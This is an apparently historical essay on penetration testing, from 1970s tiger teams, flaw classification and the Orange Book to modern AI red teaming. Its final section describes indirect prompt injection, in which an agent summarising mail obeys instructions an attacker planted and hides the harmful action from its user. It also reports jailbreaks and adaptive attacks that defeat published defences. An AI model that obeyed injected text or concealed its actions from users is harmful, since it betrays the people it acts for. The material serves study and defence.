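The students wrote that MTS gave its users "excellent security" and that such an intensive effort had found only a few critical flaws. But they also reported finding flaws at an increasing rate until they ran out of time, so the small number may reflect the length of a university term more than the security of the system. They made a better case for MTS by comparing it with other systems, since they thought that probably no large operating system of the time could withstand a determined attack. They also thought that money might now be better spent on detecting break-ins and recovering from them than on fixing more flaws.

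### Sorting the flaws

ARPA sponsored two research projects that tried to classify flaws from many systems to make such flaws easier to find. One was RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems), at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) presented the project's results for managers of government computer centres. They had a new reason to care, because the Privacy Act of 1974 required federal agencies to protect the personal records they held.

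The RISOS team analysed three operating systems. IBM's OS/MVT and the UNIVAC 1100 system were the large systems that the federal government used most. The third, TENEX, ran on the PDP-10 computer, and the team chose it partly because somebody had already studied its security in detail. The project sorted flaws into seven classes. The table gives each class a plain description and an example, mostly from earlier cases:

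| RISOS class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete parameter validation | The system does not fully check what a user supplies | Multics entry points with no checks on their arguments |
| Inconsistent parameter validation | Two parts of the system apply different rules to the same thing | A Multics gate listed twice, once closed to users and once open |
| Implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data | The system leaves its own data where users can reach it | GCOS leaving passwords in a user's memory |
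| Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | Something changes between the check and the use | The line number at Michigan |
| Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication | The system does not establish who is asking, or whether he may | MIT's printing service handing over the password file |
| Violable prohibition or limit | A rule exists, but nothing enforces it | A password too long for the space reserved for it |
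| Exploitable logic error | The program's reasoning is wrong | A routine that ignores one possible outcome of an instruction |

Choosing examples takes some judgement, because a flaw can belong to more than one class. The Michigan flaw, for example, was both a timing problem and a failure to check a user's addresses properly. A classification like this is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way of counting flaws.

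TENEX had a flaw that is hard to place for the same reason. The system compared the user's attempt with the stored password one character at a time. As Weissman explains, the comparison also stopped if it reached an unavailable page of memory. An attacker could put the first letter of his guess at the end of one page and the rest on a missing page. If the letter was wrong, the system rejected the guess at once. If it was right, the system moved on to the missing page, so the attacker knew the letter was correct. He then moved the guess along by one letter and repeated the process.

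There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter passwords, but with this flaw an attacker needed at most 26 attempts for each letter, or 208 in all. The flaw came from combining the password comparison with the handling of missing pages, neither of which was an obvious mistake by itself.

The second project was Protection Analysis, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Its researchers hoped to describe typical flaws as patterns and search other systems for them. Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek (1975) set out this approach in *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*. If it had worked well, a program could have done much of the searching, and the results would have depended far less on who ran the test.

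By Weissman's account, this pattern search proved impractical. Operating systems ran on different processors and were written in different languages, so researchers would have had to rebuild the search tools for each one at considerable cost. The patterns also tended to be specific to one system. Weissman was not a neutral judge, since he had developed a rival method that relied on people, but in the early 1990s he still expected such tools to work better as the industry settled on fewer operating systems and languages.

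### Why the same flaws kept coming back

Dennis Branstad and Theodore Linden, who wrote the foreword to the RISOS report, complained that the same flaw tended to reappear in different systems. The report itself, by Abbott and colleagues, pointed to the similarity of the systems. Most operating systems had to accept requests and addresses from programs they could not trust, so designers at different companies faced the same problem and could easily make the same mistake. The report added that manufacturers had mostly not treated security as an important design goal.

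Secrecy probably made this worse. Weissman considered records of past attacks one of the best sources of new hypotheses, but he said some of the best records were classified or belonged to the manufacturers. A designer who had never heard of a flaw in a competitor's system was likely to repeat it.

The RISOS team had the same difficulty with its own report. It gave the manufacturers lists of specific flaws, but in the published version it left out the details of any flaw that had no reasonable repair or that an attacker could have used with little more information. The seven classes were a sensible compromise, since they showed designers what kinds of mistake to avoid without revealing to attackers where to find them.

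### What another team could repeat

SDC's method made the record of a test much easier to reuse. A second team could read the forms, repeat the checks on confirmed flaws, and see which suspicions the first team had rejected or never examined. It could also start from the same sources of ideas. Managers could plan the work and estimate its cost.

Two teams using the method would not necessarily think of the same flaws. Weissman wrote that the thoroughness of a penetration test was limited by the talent, knowledge, skill and diligence of the people doing it. For some systems, sponsors used several independent teams to get different perspectives. The ranks on the forms were also guesses, and a team that guessed badly could spend six months testing for the wrong 400 flaws.

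SDC's own results varied enormously. In 1976 its testers reported finding more than 20 flaws in IBM's OS/VS2 in less than ten hours. Each tester then went on to find about one an hour, at least 40 times faster than Weissman's typical rate. The system may have been unusually weak, the testers unusually good, or their definition of a flaw unusually broad. We can't tell which from the rate alone, so an owner could use it to compare two systems only if the same people had tested both in the same way.

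The Michigan study is the best evidence that newcomers could learn the method. The evidence would be stronger if a similar class had attacked MTS without SDC's procedure, because these students also had the listings, the lectures and years of experience with the system. They concluded that understanding MTS thoroughly had helped them far more than trying to read all its code. By the end of the term, they felt that they could attack another system much more efficiently. They had learned what to look for, but they could pass on only part of that to the next team through the forms.

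## What a penetration test can prove: the argument over patching and the Orange Book

SDC's method gave a system's owner a list of confirmed flaws and a record of where the testers had looked, but the owner still didn't know how many flaws they had missed. Anderson's panel, Schell and other critics thought this ruled out "penetrate and patch", the practice of improving a system by repeatedly attacking it and repairing each flaw found.

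They argued that the defender has to close every hole but an attacker needs only one, so a penetration test's success and failure are not equally strong evidence.

A successful break-in could outweigh a system owner's own tests, as the Defense Intelligence Agency found with DIAOLS. The agency wanted to keep data of different classifications on this system, which ran on an early version of GCOS. It tested DIAOLS extensively itself, and in July 1971 it let in test teams from the rest of the intelligence community. By August 1972 the teams had taken control of the operating system from a remote terminal. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* quotes the verdict that the test was "a disaster" for the agency, which never got DIAOLS certified for mixed use.

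Schaefer writes that some manufacturers asked tiger teams to attack their products and, when a team found nothing, advertised this as a strength. He adds that a new team could generally break into such a system within a couple of weeks. Anderson's panel had heard of no failed attacks by 1972, but some did fail, and those failures wrongly suggested that the systems were secure.

### Two teams and thirty flaws

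A hypothetical example shows how many flaws a good search can miss. Two teams attack the same system separately. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found.

The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 flaws, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws in the system, its 20 flaws imply a total of 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five are left. Even if the owner repairs all 25 perfectly, an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each remaining flaw, independently of the others. He misses all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so he has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one.

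When the system had 30 flaws, the attacker's chance of breaking in was 99.9 per cent. The owner has removed five-sixths of the flaws but reduced that chance by only a third. Even if one flaw remained, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent attackers of the same ability would find it.

The estimate of 30 depends on the two searches being independent, and real searches seldom are. Both teams may have read the same manuals and used Weissman's list of ten productive places to look, and both will tend to find the easy flaws. Their findings then overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, which makes the estimated total too low.

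Suppose the system has another 15 flaws of a kind that neither team thinks to look for. The lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 45 and 20 flaws remain. An attacker who does think to look for them, with the same 20 per cent chance for each flaw, gets in about 99 per cent of the time. The owner can't detect this mistake from the two lists. He could also overestimate the total by giving each team a different part of the system, since their lists would then have little overlap.

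Schaefer's recollections suggest that real teams and real repairs were both worse than those assumed in these figures. After all of a system's known flaws had supposedly been fixed, a new team usually found more exploitable flaws, often of a completely different kind. The repairs also generally introduced new flaws, and tiger teams learned to attack the patches first.

### How much a failed attack is worth

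Similar invented figures can test Anderson's view that a failed attack leaves the security of a system unknown. If 50 of 100 systems have no flaws and the other 50 have five each, a team with a 20 per cent chance of finding each flaw will fail against all 50 flawless systems and about 16 of the others. About 75 per cent of the 66 or so surviving systems are therefore flawless, compared with 50 per cent of all the systems before the test, so a failed attack gives the owner some evidence that the system is secure.

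He learns much less if the flawed systems have only one flaw each. The team then fails against 40 of them, so only 56 per cent of the systems that withstand the attack are flawless. Raising that figure above 95 per cent would take 14 failed attacks by independent teams.

A failed attack is therefore fair evidence that a system does not have many flaws, but poor evidence that it has none. Anderson's "unknown" is too strong as a general statement, but the Air Force wanted to let uncleared programmers use a machine that held secret files, and there even one flaw mattered. The calculation also depends on the team's chance of finding each flaw, which nobody knew how to measure.

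### A part small enough to check

The panel proposed instead to reduce the amount of software that had to be correct. Anderson complained that designers had no model of what security required, so they added protections wherever these seemed useful. Nobody could then tell whether every part that needed a check had one, and no known method of testing could show when the system had become secure.

The panel's reference monitor was to replace these scattered techniques with one mechanism. It had to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test completely, and every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device had to go through it. If the designers let a program skip the checks, that program becomes part of the mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. A security kernel implements the reference monitor in a small core of software and the hardware it relies on. MacKenzie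 and Pottinger call this a shift in design philosophy, because designers would build the controls into a separate, primitive operating system directly on top of the hardware instead of adding them to an existing one.

The defender's task then becomes much smaller, because only a mistake in the kernel could give Adams access to Baker's assessment. In GCOS, a mistake almost anywhere in the privileged code might do so. According to Schaefer, many researchers repeated "almost as a mantra" that if the good guys wrote the kernel, an enemy could write the rest of the operating system.

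To prove a kernel correct, its designers first have to define what "correct" means. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known definition at MITRE in the early 1970s. Their model's two main rules are that a program may not read information classified above its user's clearance, and that a program with access to highly classified information may not write it into anything with a lower classification.

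The second rule, which they called the star property, defeats the usual Trojan horse. If Baker runs Adams's sorting program, the program can read her assessment but can't copy it into a Secret file for Adams to open. ADEPT-50's high-water mark had given this protection only to new files.

With such a definition, a mathematician can try to prove that every operation in the kernel follows the rules for all possible inputs, including those no tester would think of. Such a proof still took a great deal of work for a large system. In 1974 the core of Multics had about 44,000 lines of code, and trusted programs outside it had another 10,000. Van Vleck writes that MIT's prototypes would have cut the core roughly in half but noticeably slowed the system. Honeywell did build a kernel for a smaller computer, the SCOMP.

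### Leaks through a correct kernel

Two programs can communicate without opening each other's files. Suppose Adams has hidden a Trojan horse in a program that Baker runs, and both users share a disk. The Trojan horse fills the disk to signal a 1 and frees some space to signal a 0. Once a second, Adams's program tries to save a small file and records whether it fits. Adams receives the assessment one bit at a time, without reading a file above his clearance. Specialists call this a covert channel. Some covert channels change something stored, such as the free space on a disk, and others change how quickly the computer responds.

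Designers could narrow these channels but seldom close them, because users who share a computer have to share some of its resources. Giving each user a fixed part of the disk would stop this leak but would waste a lot of space. The American government's later guidance was therefore a compromise. It classed more than 100 bits a second as a high rate, because many terminals ran at about that speed, and less than one bit a second as acceptable in most settings.

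A page of 3,000 eight-bit characters leaks in four minutes at 100 bits a second and in nearly seven hours at one bit a second. But a 56-bit cipher key, the standard length at the time, leaks in less than a minute even at the slower rate, so a limit that protects documents may be useless for keys.

Some programs also have to break the rules. When an officer declassifies a document, the computer must move information from a higher level to a lower one. A scheduler, which decides whose program runs next, works badly unless it can see jobs at every level. The designers had to trust such programs, but Schaefer points out that a Trojan horse could use even a faultless scheduler to send signals.

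*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a Navy experiment with electronic messages in which a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model proved almost unusable. Exceptions to the model's rules made such systems usable, but a proof that the kernel followed those rules then covered only part of what the system did.

By the late 1970s, researchers had begun to call such systems "trusted" instead of "secure". They also replaced "security kernel" with "trusted computing base", meaning all the parts that security depends on. Schaefer regrets the second change because it led people to stop requiring that the mechanism be simple.

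### The Orange Book

In 1981 the Defense Department set up a centre at the NSA to evaluate commercial computers. Schell became its deputy director, and Schaefer arrived as chief scientist the next year. On 15 August 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. The Orange Book graded systems by their security features, by how well the makers could show that the design was sound, and by how well the product stood up to testing, rather than choosing between kernels and penetration tests.

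In December 1985 the criteria became a department-wide standard. *DoD Standard 5200.28* lists changes including a rewritten foreword and the centre's new name, the National Computer Security Center. By then evaluators had tried the criteria on real products and found many problems with the wording. Schaefer recalls that the centre's management refused to change the wording because it feared delaying the standard, so he and his colleagues had to defend criteria they knew were flawed.

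Class D was for products that had failed. The other six were:

| Class | Main features | What testing had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | There is no obvious way around the controls |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does | There is also no obvious way to reach those records or the passwords |
| B1 | Users and files have classification labels | Experts have analysed the design and code, and the maker has removed or neutralised the flaws they found |
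| B2 | The design is well structured, with a formal policy and an analysis of covert channels | The system is "relatively resistant to penetration" |
| B3 | The design meets the requirements of a reference monitor | The system is "resistant to penetration", with no design flaws and only a few correctable coding flaws |
| A1 | The features are those of B3, with a formally verified design | The product also matches its formal specification |

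The authors gave no measure of resistance, so the evaluators had to judge it. They did give guidance on who should test and for how long. Testers in every division had to know SDC's flaw hypothesis methodology or an equivalent, and had to take the maker's course on how the system worked inside. The other minimums rose with the rating:

| Division | Smallest team | Attacks designed by the team | Duration | Hands-on time |
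|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Two people with bachelor's degrees | 5 | 1 to 3 months | 20 hours in all |
| B | Two with bachelor's degrees, one with a master's | 15 | 2 to 4 months | 30 hours each |
| A | One with a bachelor's degree, two with master's | 25 | 3 to 6 months | 50 hours each |

Division B required one member of the team to have experience of an earlier security test, and division A required two. At least one tester in division A also had to be able to do work as difficult as adding a device driver to the operating system.

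These rules partly address Anderson's complaint that the result depended on the team. They set a minimum for the team's training and effort, but a degree is weak evidence of a talent for finding flaws, and 25 unimaginative attacks would have met the quota. The smallest team allowed for division A could finish after a total of 150 hands-on hours. Karger and Schell spent about 257 hours on their attacks on Multics, though that figure included much of their preparation.

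### Multics earns a B2

The Orange Book's requirements for B2 were written with Multics in mind. Olin Sibert, a consultant who joined the evaluation team, recalls some effort to make sure Multics could pass. The centre's senior staff still expected testers to break in more than once.

The evaluation began in December 1982, and the penetration testing ran from February to July 1984. Deborah Downs led the team and trained it in the flaw hypothesis methodology. Sibert knew Multics well and was highly confident that nobody would find a serious flaw.

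On the first day the team met at MITRE and suggested hypotheses. That evening Sibert thought of an attack on the code that kept track of directories. Multics let a user create a link, a file entry that contained only the name of another file. The name could be up to 168 characters long, and Sibert disguised a false directory entry as one of these names. He got the operating system to treat the entry as real, which let him create his own gate into ring 0. He demonstrated the attack the next day, and later wrote that his earlier confidence had been hubris.

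The team found four more flaws that let a user take over the machine. One was in a routine that took a ring number as input and used it to determine where in a table to write. The routine rejected numbers that were too low but not numbers that were too high, so a user could make it write far beyond the end of the table by giving a large enough number.

The testers also read printed listings of the core page by page, looking for data that a user could change between a check and its use. The newer Multics hardware checked a user's rights at the moment of use, but it couldn't stop the user from changing a value afterwards. Programmers still had to write routines that copied the value into protected memory before checking it, and a decade after the first repairs, many routines did not do this.

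According to the official report, the team wrote 106 flaw hypotheses, examined 84 and confirmed 70. Three-quarters of the confirmed flaws were not exploitable, leaving 17 or 18 that were. Sibert remembers five critical flaws and about a dozen minor ones, so he may have been counting only the exploitable ones. Most were simple programming errors, and none was a design mistake. He estimates the search took one or two person-years, far more than the guidance demanded.

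Honeywell fixed every flaw that was not trivial. The Orange Book called for a new test after such repairs, but Sibert doesn't recall the team deliberately running one. He says most of the repairs were too obvious to need it. In the summer of 1985, the evaluators ran a separate series of functional tests and found about 72 more flaws, most of them also harmless.

Missing features caused more trouble than the break-ins, which did not endanger the rating. Multics did not record successful attempts to open files, for example, and its documentation and functional tests were inadequate. It received its B2 in the summer of 1985, partly because of promises about future documents and tests. Honeywell's computer business, by then under the French company Bull, cancelled the product in June 1986, the month the final report appeared, and the promised work was never done.

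A B2 rating therefore meant that a competent team had searched hard, that the maker had repaired the flaws the team found, and that those flaws seemed to come from careless coding rather than bad design. Because the team knew the system so well, the rating was more informative than a report saying only that an attack had failed, but it was not evidence that the number of critical flaws had fallen from five to zero.

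### Why the scheme declined

Lipner lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some of successive versions of the same product. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only 15 were at B2 or higher. The Orange Book was written in the expectation that manufacturers would start at C2 and move up to higher ratings.

Lipner, who had served on Anderson's panel and reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, mainly blames weak demand. Commercial customers had no use for military labels, and even government agencies bought few of the better systems. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of buyers. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix, then gave it to a security company rather than keep selling it.

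The government reduced demand in small ways. The Air Force once asked for a B2 system when Multics was the only one on the list, and the procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive. Schaefer adds that he couldn't persuade the centre's director or most of its office chiefs to use any of the products the centre had approved.

Schaefer puts more weight on the evaluations. He and his co-authors thought they had written clearly, but found they disagreed about what their words meant. Evaluators began to treat each ruling on a disputed phrase like a legal precedent, and a ruling could take weeks, months or years. Some manufacturers gave up because their hardware had become obsolete in the meantime.

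The rulings also tended to add requirements. Earl Boebert, who had promoted Multics within Honeywell, called this "criteria creep" and thought it had killed the scheme. As attackers improved, evaluators interpreted the same words more strictly, so a company seeking a rating in 1983 paid more than one that had sought it in 1981. But if the centre had frozen its interpretations, it would have been approving products based on outdated threats.

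Evaluation results were hard to predict. An early draft of the Orange Book named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files, as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF got only a C1. Lipner recalls that the dispute concerned old data left behind in new files. Schaefer says RACF failed because IBM let customers switch off the record of users' actions to save time. Both men were close to the events, and both complaints may have been true.

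From 1987 the government concentrated on the Orange Book's lower classes, with the slogan "C2 by '92". Agencies that handled national security information had to use C2 systems, and most large manufacturers complied. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book.

By then independent researchers were regularly finding holes in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. This is damaging evidence against the ratings that most products held, but it isn't much evidence about kernels, because few products had one and hardly anybody used those products.

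Lipner thinks the scheme failed if it was meant to produce a large supply of highly secure systems. It did better at getting ordinary manufacturers to include access controls and records of use, though he is unsure whether they would have done so anyway. Schaefer still defends the scheme's fixed, ranked classes because he thinks they were easier for buyers to understand than the Common Criteria, which lets products be evaluated against many slightly different sets of requirements.

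### What the break-ins achieved

Defenders of penetration tests could reply that a test may be useful without certifying anything, because it can persuade sponsors and show designers their mistakes. The critics largely accepted this. Schell helped write criteria that made such tests compulsory. Van Vleck credits him with the lesson that "penetrate and patch" doesn't work, but also with the lesson that even a proof of security needs thorough testing to back it up.

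Penetration tests had mixed success in persuading sponsors. The break-in to DIAOLS kept secrets off an unsafe system. But Weissman sold SDC's tests in the hope that alarmed clients would pay to have their systems rebuilt, and Schaefer says this didn't happen. A live demonstration could win over sceptical clients, but some still decided that nobody would go to so much trouble. Convinced clients often couldn't afford the solution, because the flaws were in a manufacturer's product that no single customer could pay to redesign. They asked for patches and ordered SDC not to tell anyone about the flaws that remained.

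The tests did more for designers. Schaefer thinks the tiger teams' most useful product was worked examples that taught researchers which designs resisted attack. The Multics developers had believed that a good architecture and careful programming were enough, but break-ins in the 1970s and again in 1984 showed them how many mistakes had accumulated in the code.

Honeywell changed its procedures as a result. After the rating, every change to the security code went through the usual review, then a separate audit by people trained to do it, and then a set of security tests. The developer who ran the audits for about two years remembers that they turned up very few problems. The programmers may have become more careful, or the auditors may have missed some problems, as a tiger team that finds nothing may have done.

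## Attack tests of AI models

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also have people attack those systems, usually before release. They mostly call this red teaming, whereas the teams that broke into computers in the 1970s were called tiger teams. AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave in ways its developer wants to prevent, which covers much more than breaking into a machine.

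Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training on enormous amounts of text, not from rules that programmers write line by line. Further training makes it follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Nobody can read a model's numbers the way the students who attacked the Michigan system could read its program listings.

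### How the term spread

*How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that a red team in cybersecurity usually tries to get into a particular system, but that the definition is "fuzzier" in AI.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was among the early works to propose penetration testing for AI. It recommended exercises on AI in cyber attack and defence, and on inputs that fool learning systems. It also asked what AI testers could learn from physical penetration tests.

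Microsoft set up its AI red team in the same year. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for ordinary security flaws and for ways to make older kinds of AI misclassify their inputs. After ChatGPT was released in 2022, the team spent more of its time on the text and pictures that Microsoft's products might produce.

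By 2023 the term "red teaming" was broad enough to include almost any search for faults. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes a US presidential order that defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify who should do it, what access they should have, or what should happen afterwards. The government has since rescinded the order.

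Testers look for several problems, including misuse, where a user wants the model's help with something harmful. Getting a model to break its developer's rules is called a jailbreak. In one Microsoft operation, testers showed that a model with weak safeguards could hold a spoken conversation meant to defraud someone.

Testers also look for harmful output that nobody was trying to get. Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning their sex, then labelled the 50 images from each request by hand to check for stereotypes. This test was useful, but it was not a penetration test because it had no attacker.

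Agent hijacking is the attack on AI models that most resembles the older break-ins. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it read mail, change files or buy things. Suppose Baker, the analyst with the Top Secret clearance, asks an agent to summarise her mail, and Adams has sent her a message containing instructions for the agent. If the agent follows them, it acts with Baker's rights, just as Adams's Trojan horse did when she ran his sorting program. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

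It also resembles the FORTRAN attack on GCOS, in which the processor executed a number as an instruction. Computer designers could prevent that kind of attack by marking parts of memory as data only. But a language model receives Baker's request and Adams's message as the same kind of text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues write that models often have trouble telling instructions from data.

### Eighty operations at Microsoft

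Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team describes each attack under fixed headings, including the system, the person the testers imitated, the methods, the weakness and the possible harm. The format resembles SDC's one-page forms, though SDC also kept records of suspected flaws that testing did not confirm. Microsoft's paper on the operations contains five case studies and eight general lessons but no success rate, so it is better evidence of the kinds of weakness testers find than of how often attacks succeed.

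One of the five cases involved a kind of software flaw that was already familiar twenty years earlier and had nothing to do with the AI model. A video-processing product used an outdated component, which let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues use such cases to argue that testers should attack the whole product, because a team that only types prompts will miss flaws in the software around the model.

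### Two public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has gathered many more attacks on agents by offering prizes to the public. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants attacked simulated agents without knowing which company's model they faced. Each agent had rules to follow, such as not giving one patient another patient's medical records. An automated system judged each attack first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

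*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that tested only attacks through the text an agent reads. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent took a particular harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. For example, an agent sorting mail might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

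| | Contest of spring 2025 | Contest published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The success rates per attempt are almost the same, but they can seem further apart because the 2025 paper gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent per user session, and a session could evidently include several attempts. By that measure, attacks through outside text succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct requests 5.7 per cent. The contests used different models, scenarios and definitions of success, so the similar rates per attempt don't show that agents had stayed equally vulnerable.

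Every model in both contests failed at least some of the time. In the later contest, the failure rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13.

Even a success rate of half a per cent matters when an attacker can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. The real chances were uneven. Nobody beat Opus in the other 24 scenarios, so its failure rate in the scenarios where it did fail was probably higher than the average.

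The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The contestants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks, like the Michigan students, who were still finding flaws when their term ended.

Dziemian and colleagues caution against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause, which an outside attacker would have to find out. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, to make the comparison fair to models without it. The researchers later tested one model both ways with a set of known attacks, which succeeded 35 per cent of the time without reasoning and 30 per cent with it. All the models in the contest date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about later models.

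### Defences that only their designers had tested

The Defense Intelligence Agency tested DIAOLS extensively before outsiders took control of it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

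MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, failed 2 per cent of the time on a standard collection of attacks and 96 per cent of the time on attacks adapted to it. Two other defences, which rearrange or mark the text to keep the model to the user's request, failed as little as 1 per cent of the time on the standard attacks and more than 95 per cent of the time on adapted ones.

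The designers had mostly tested their defences with a fixed list of old attacks, or with automatic attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The Ware task force's proposed attacking program had the same limitation. A fixed list is an even weaker test if the designer has trained the defence on similar attacks.

The study also shows how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. A defence called MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and looks for suspicious actions that occur both times. Attackers succeeded 76 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95 per cent when they had its full description.

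Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, an automatic search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the humans succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and they did not try to measure how much each attack cost. Karger and Schell had estimated this for their attacks on Multics. Without such figures, an owner can't tell whether a defence would deter a casual attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters that look for suspicious text are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. But they conclude, much as Anderson did, that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

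### The same weakness in many models

Different operating systems had often shared the same flaws. Dziemian and colleagues checked whether models do too by running 2,679 successful attacks from their contest against all 13 models and two others. Of the 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus.

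They also found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. This is good evidence that the models shared a weakness, but it doesn't show that many people found it independently.

Dziemian and colleagues suspect that models share weaknesses because developers train them in similar ways to follow instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* offers some support for this, since it found that the same attacks tended to work on models from the same company.

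Attacks on AI models are classified differently from weaknesses in operating systems. The seven RISOS classes described programmers' mistakes, such as failing to check an address. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into 27 strategies based on what the attacker wrote. They could not sort by the mistake in the model because nobody could identify it. A designer can use the RISOS list to decide what to check in his own code, but a list of attack strategies mainly helps him choose what to test.

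*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording each lasting weakness as a class and each attack as an example of it. Cybersecurity specialists already do this with software flaws. This practice should at least stop a developer from blocking one wording of an attack and declaring the problem solved.

### Rules that nothing enforces

Access rules like those of ADEPT-50 let testers define exactly what counted as a break-in. A language model has no table of who may obtain what. Its developer may publish rules about harmful content, but applying them takes judgement.

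Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers on attacking AI models. Of these, 69 covered only risks that people may reasonably disagree about, such as offensive language, while just 19 covered only risks that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaking private data. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, judges at one public contest worked through a weekend to evaluate every report by hand.

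Agents are easier to judge because they take actions. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in the later Gray Swan contest, in 2025, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. The agents also had explicit written policies, so some AI systems do have a specification.

But an agent's model reads such a policy as text, in the same stream as the attacker's message, and may give the message more weight. ADEPT-50, by contrast, checked Adams's rights in code that his words could not affect, so it refused him whatever he typed.

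### Attacks that work only sometimes

Some early attacks on computers depended on timing, but a tester who understood the flaw could usually repeat the result. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A single success proves that an attack is possible, but the owner can't infer from it whether the attack will work once in two attempts or once in a thousand.

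It also makes a failed test harder to interpret. Suppose an attack works one time in 50. A tester who thinks of it and tries it ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and if it does, will probably rule it out. In the older tests, the main worry was that the team had not thought of the attack at all.

Microsoft's team deals with this partly through its software, PyRIT, which can send many versions of a prompt and score the answers. This helps the testers estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automatic scoring adequate for simple cases such as explicit sexual content, but they still needed specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons.

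### Repairs by retraining

A Multics programmer who repaired a routine changed only a few lines. Developers often repair an AI model by training it further, which changes numbers that many different behaviours depend on, so a repair can have side effects. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which models trained to avoid dangerous answers also refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

For the same reason, later training for another purpose could undo a repair. The large tests of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence of how often this happens, because they did not follow repaired flaws through later versions of a model. Repairs to operating systems also introduced new flaws, but programmers could compare the old and new listings to see what had changed, whereas a model's developer has to test the behaviour again.

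Some repairs never reach other companies. In 2023, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI, which made the attack less likely to work, but Sinha and colleagues write that Google later released models with the same weakness. Manufacturers in the 1970s had the same communication problem when they kept flaws in their products secret.

Microsoft openly uses a form of penetrate and patch. It repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models until they withstood a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, and don't claim that this process makes a model secure. They cite theoretical work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some prompt will elicit it.

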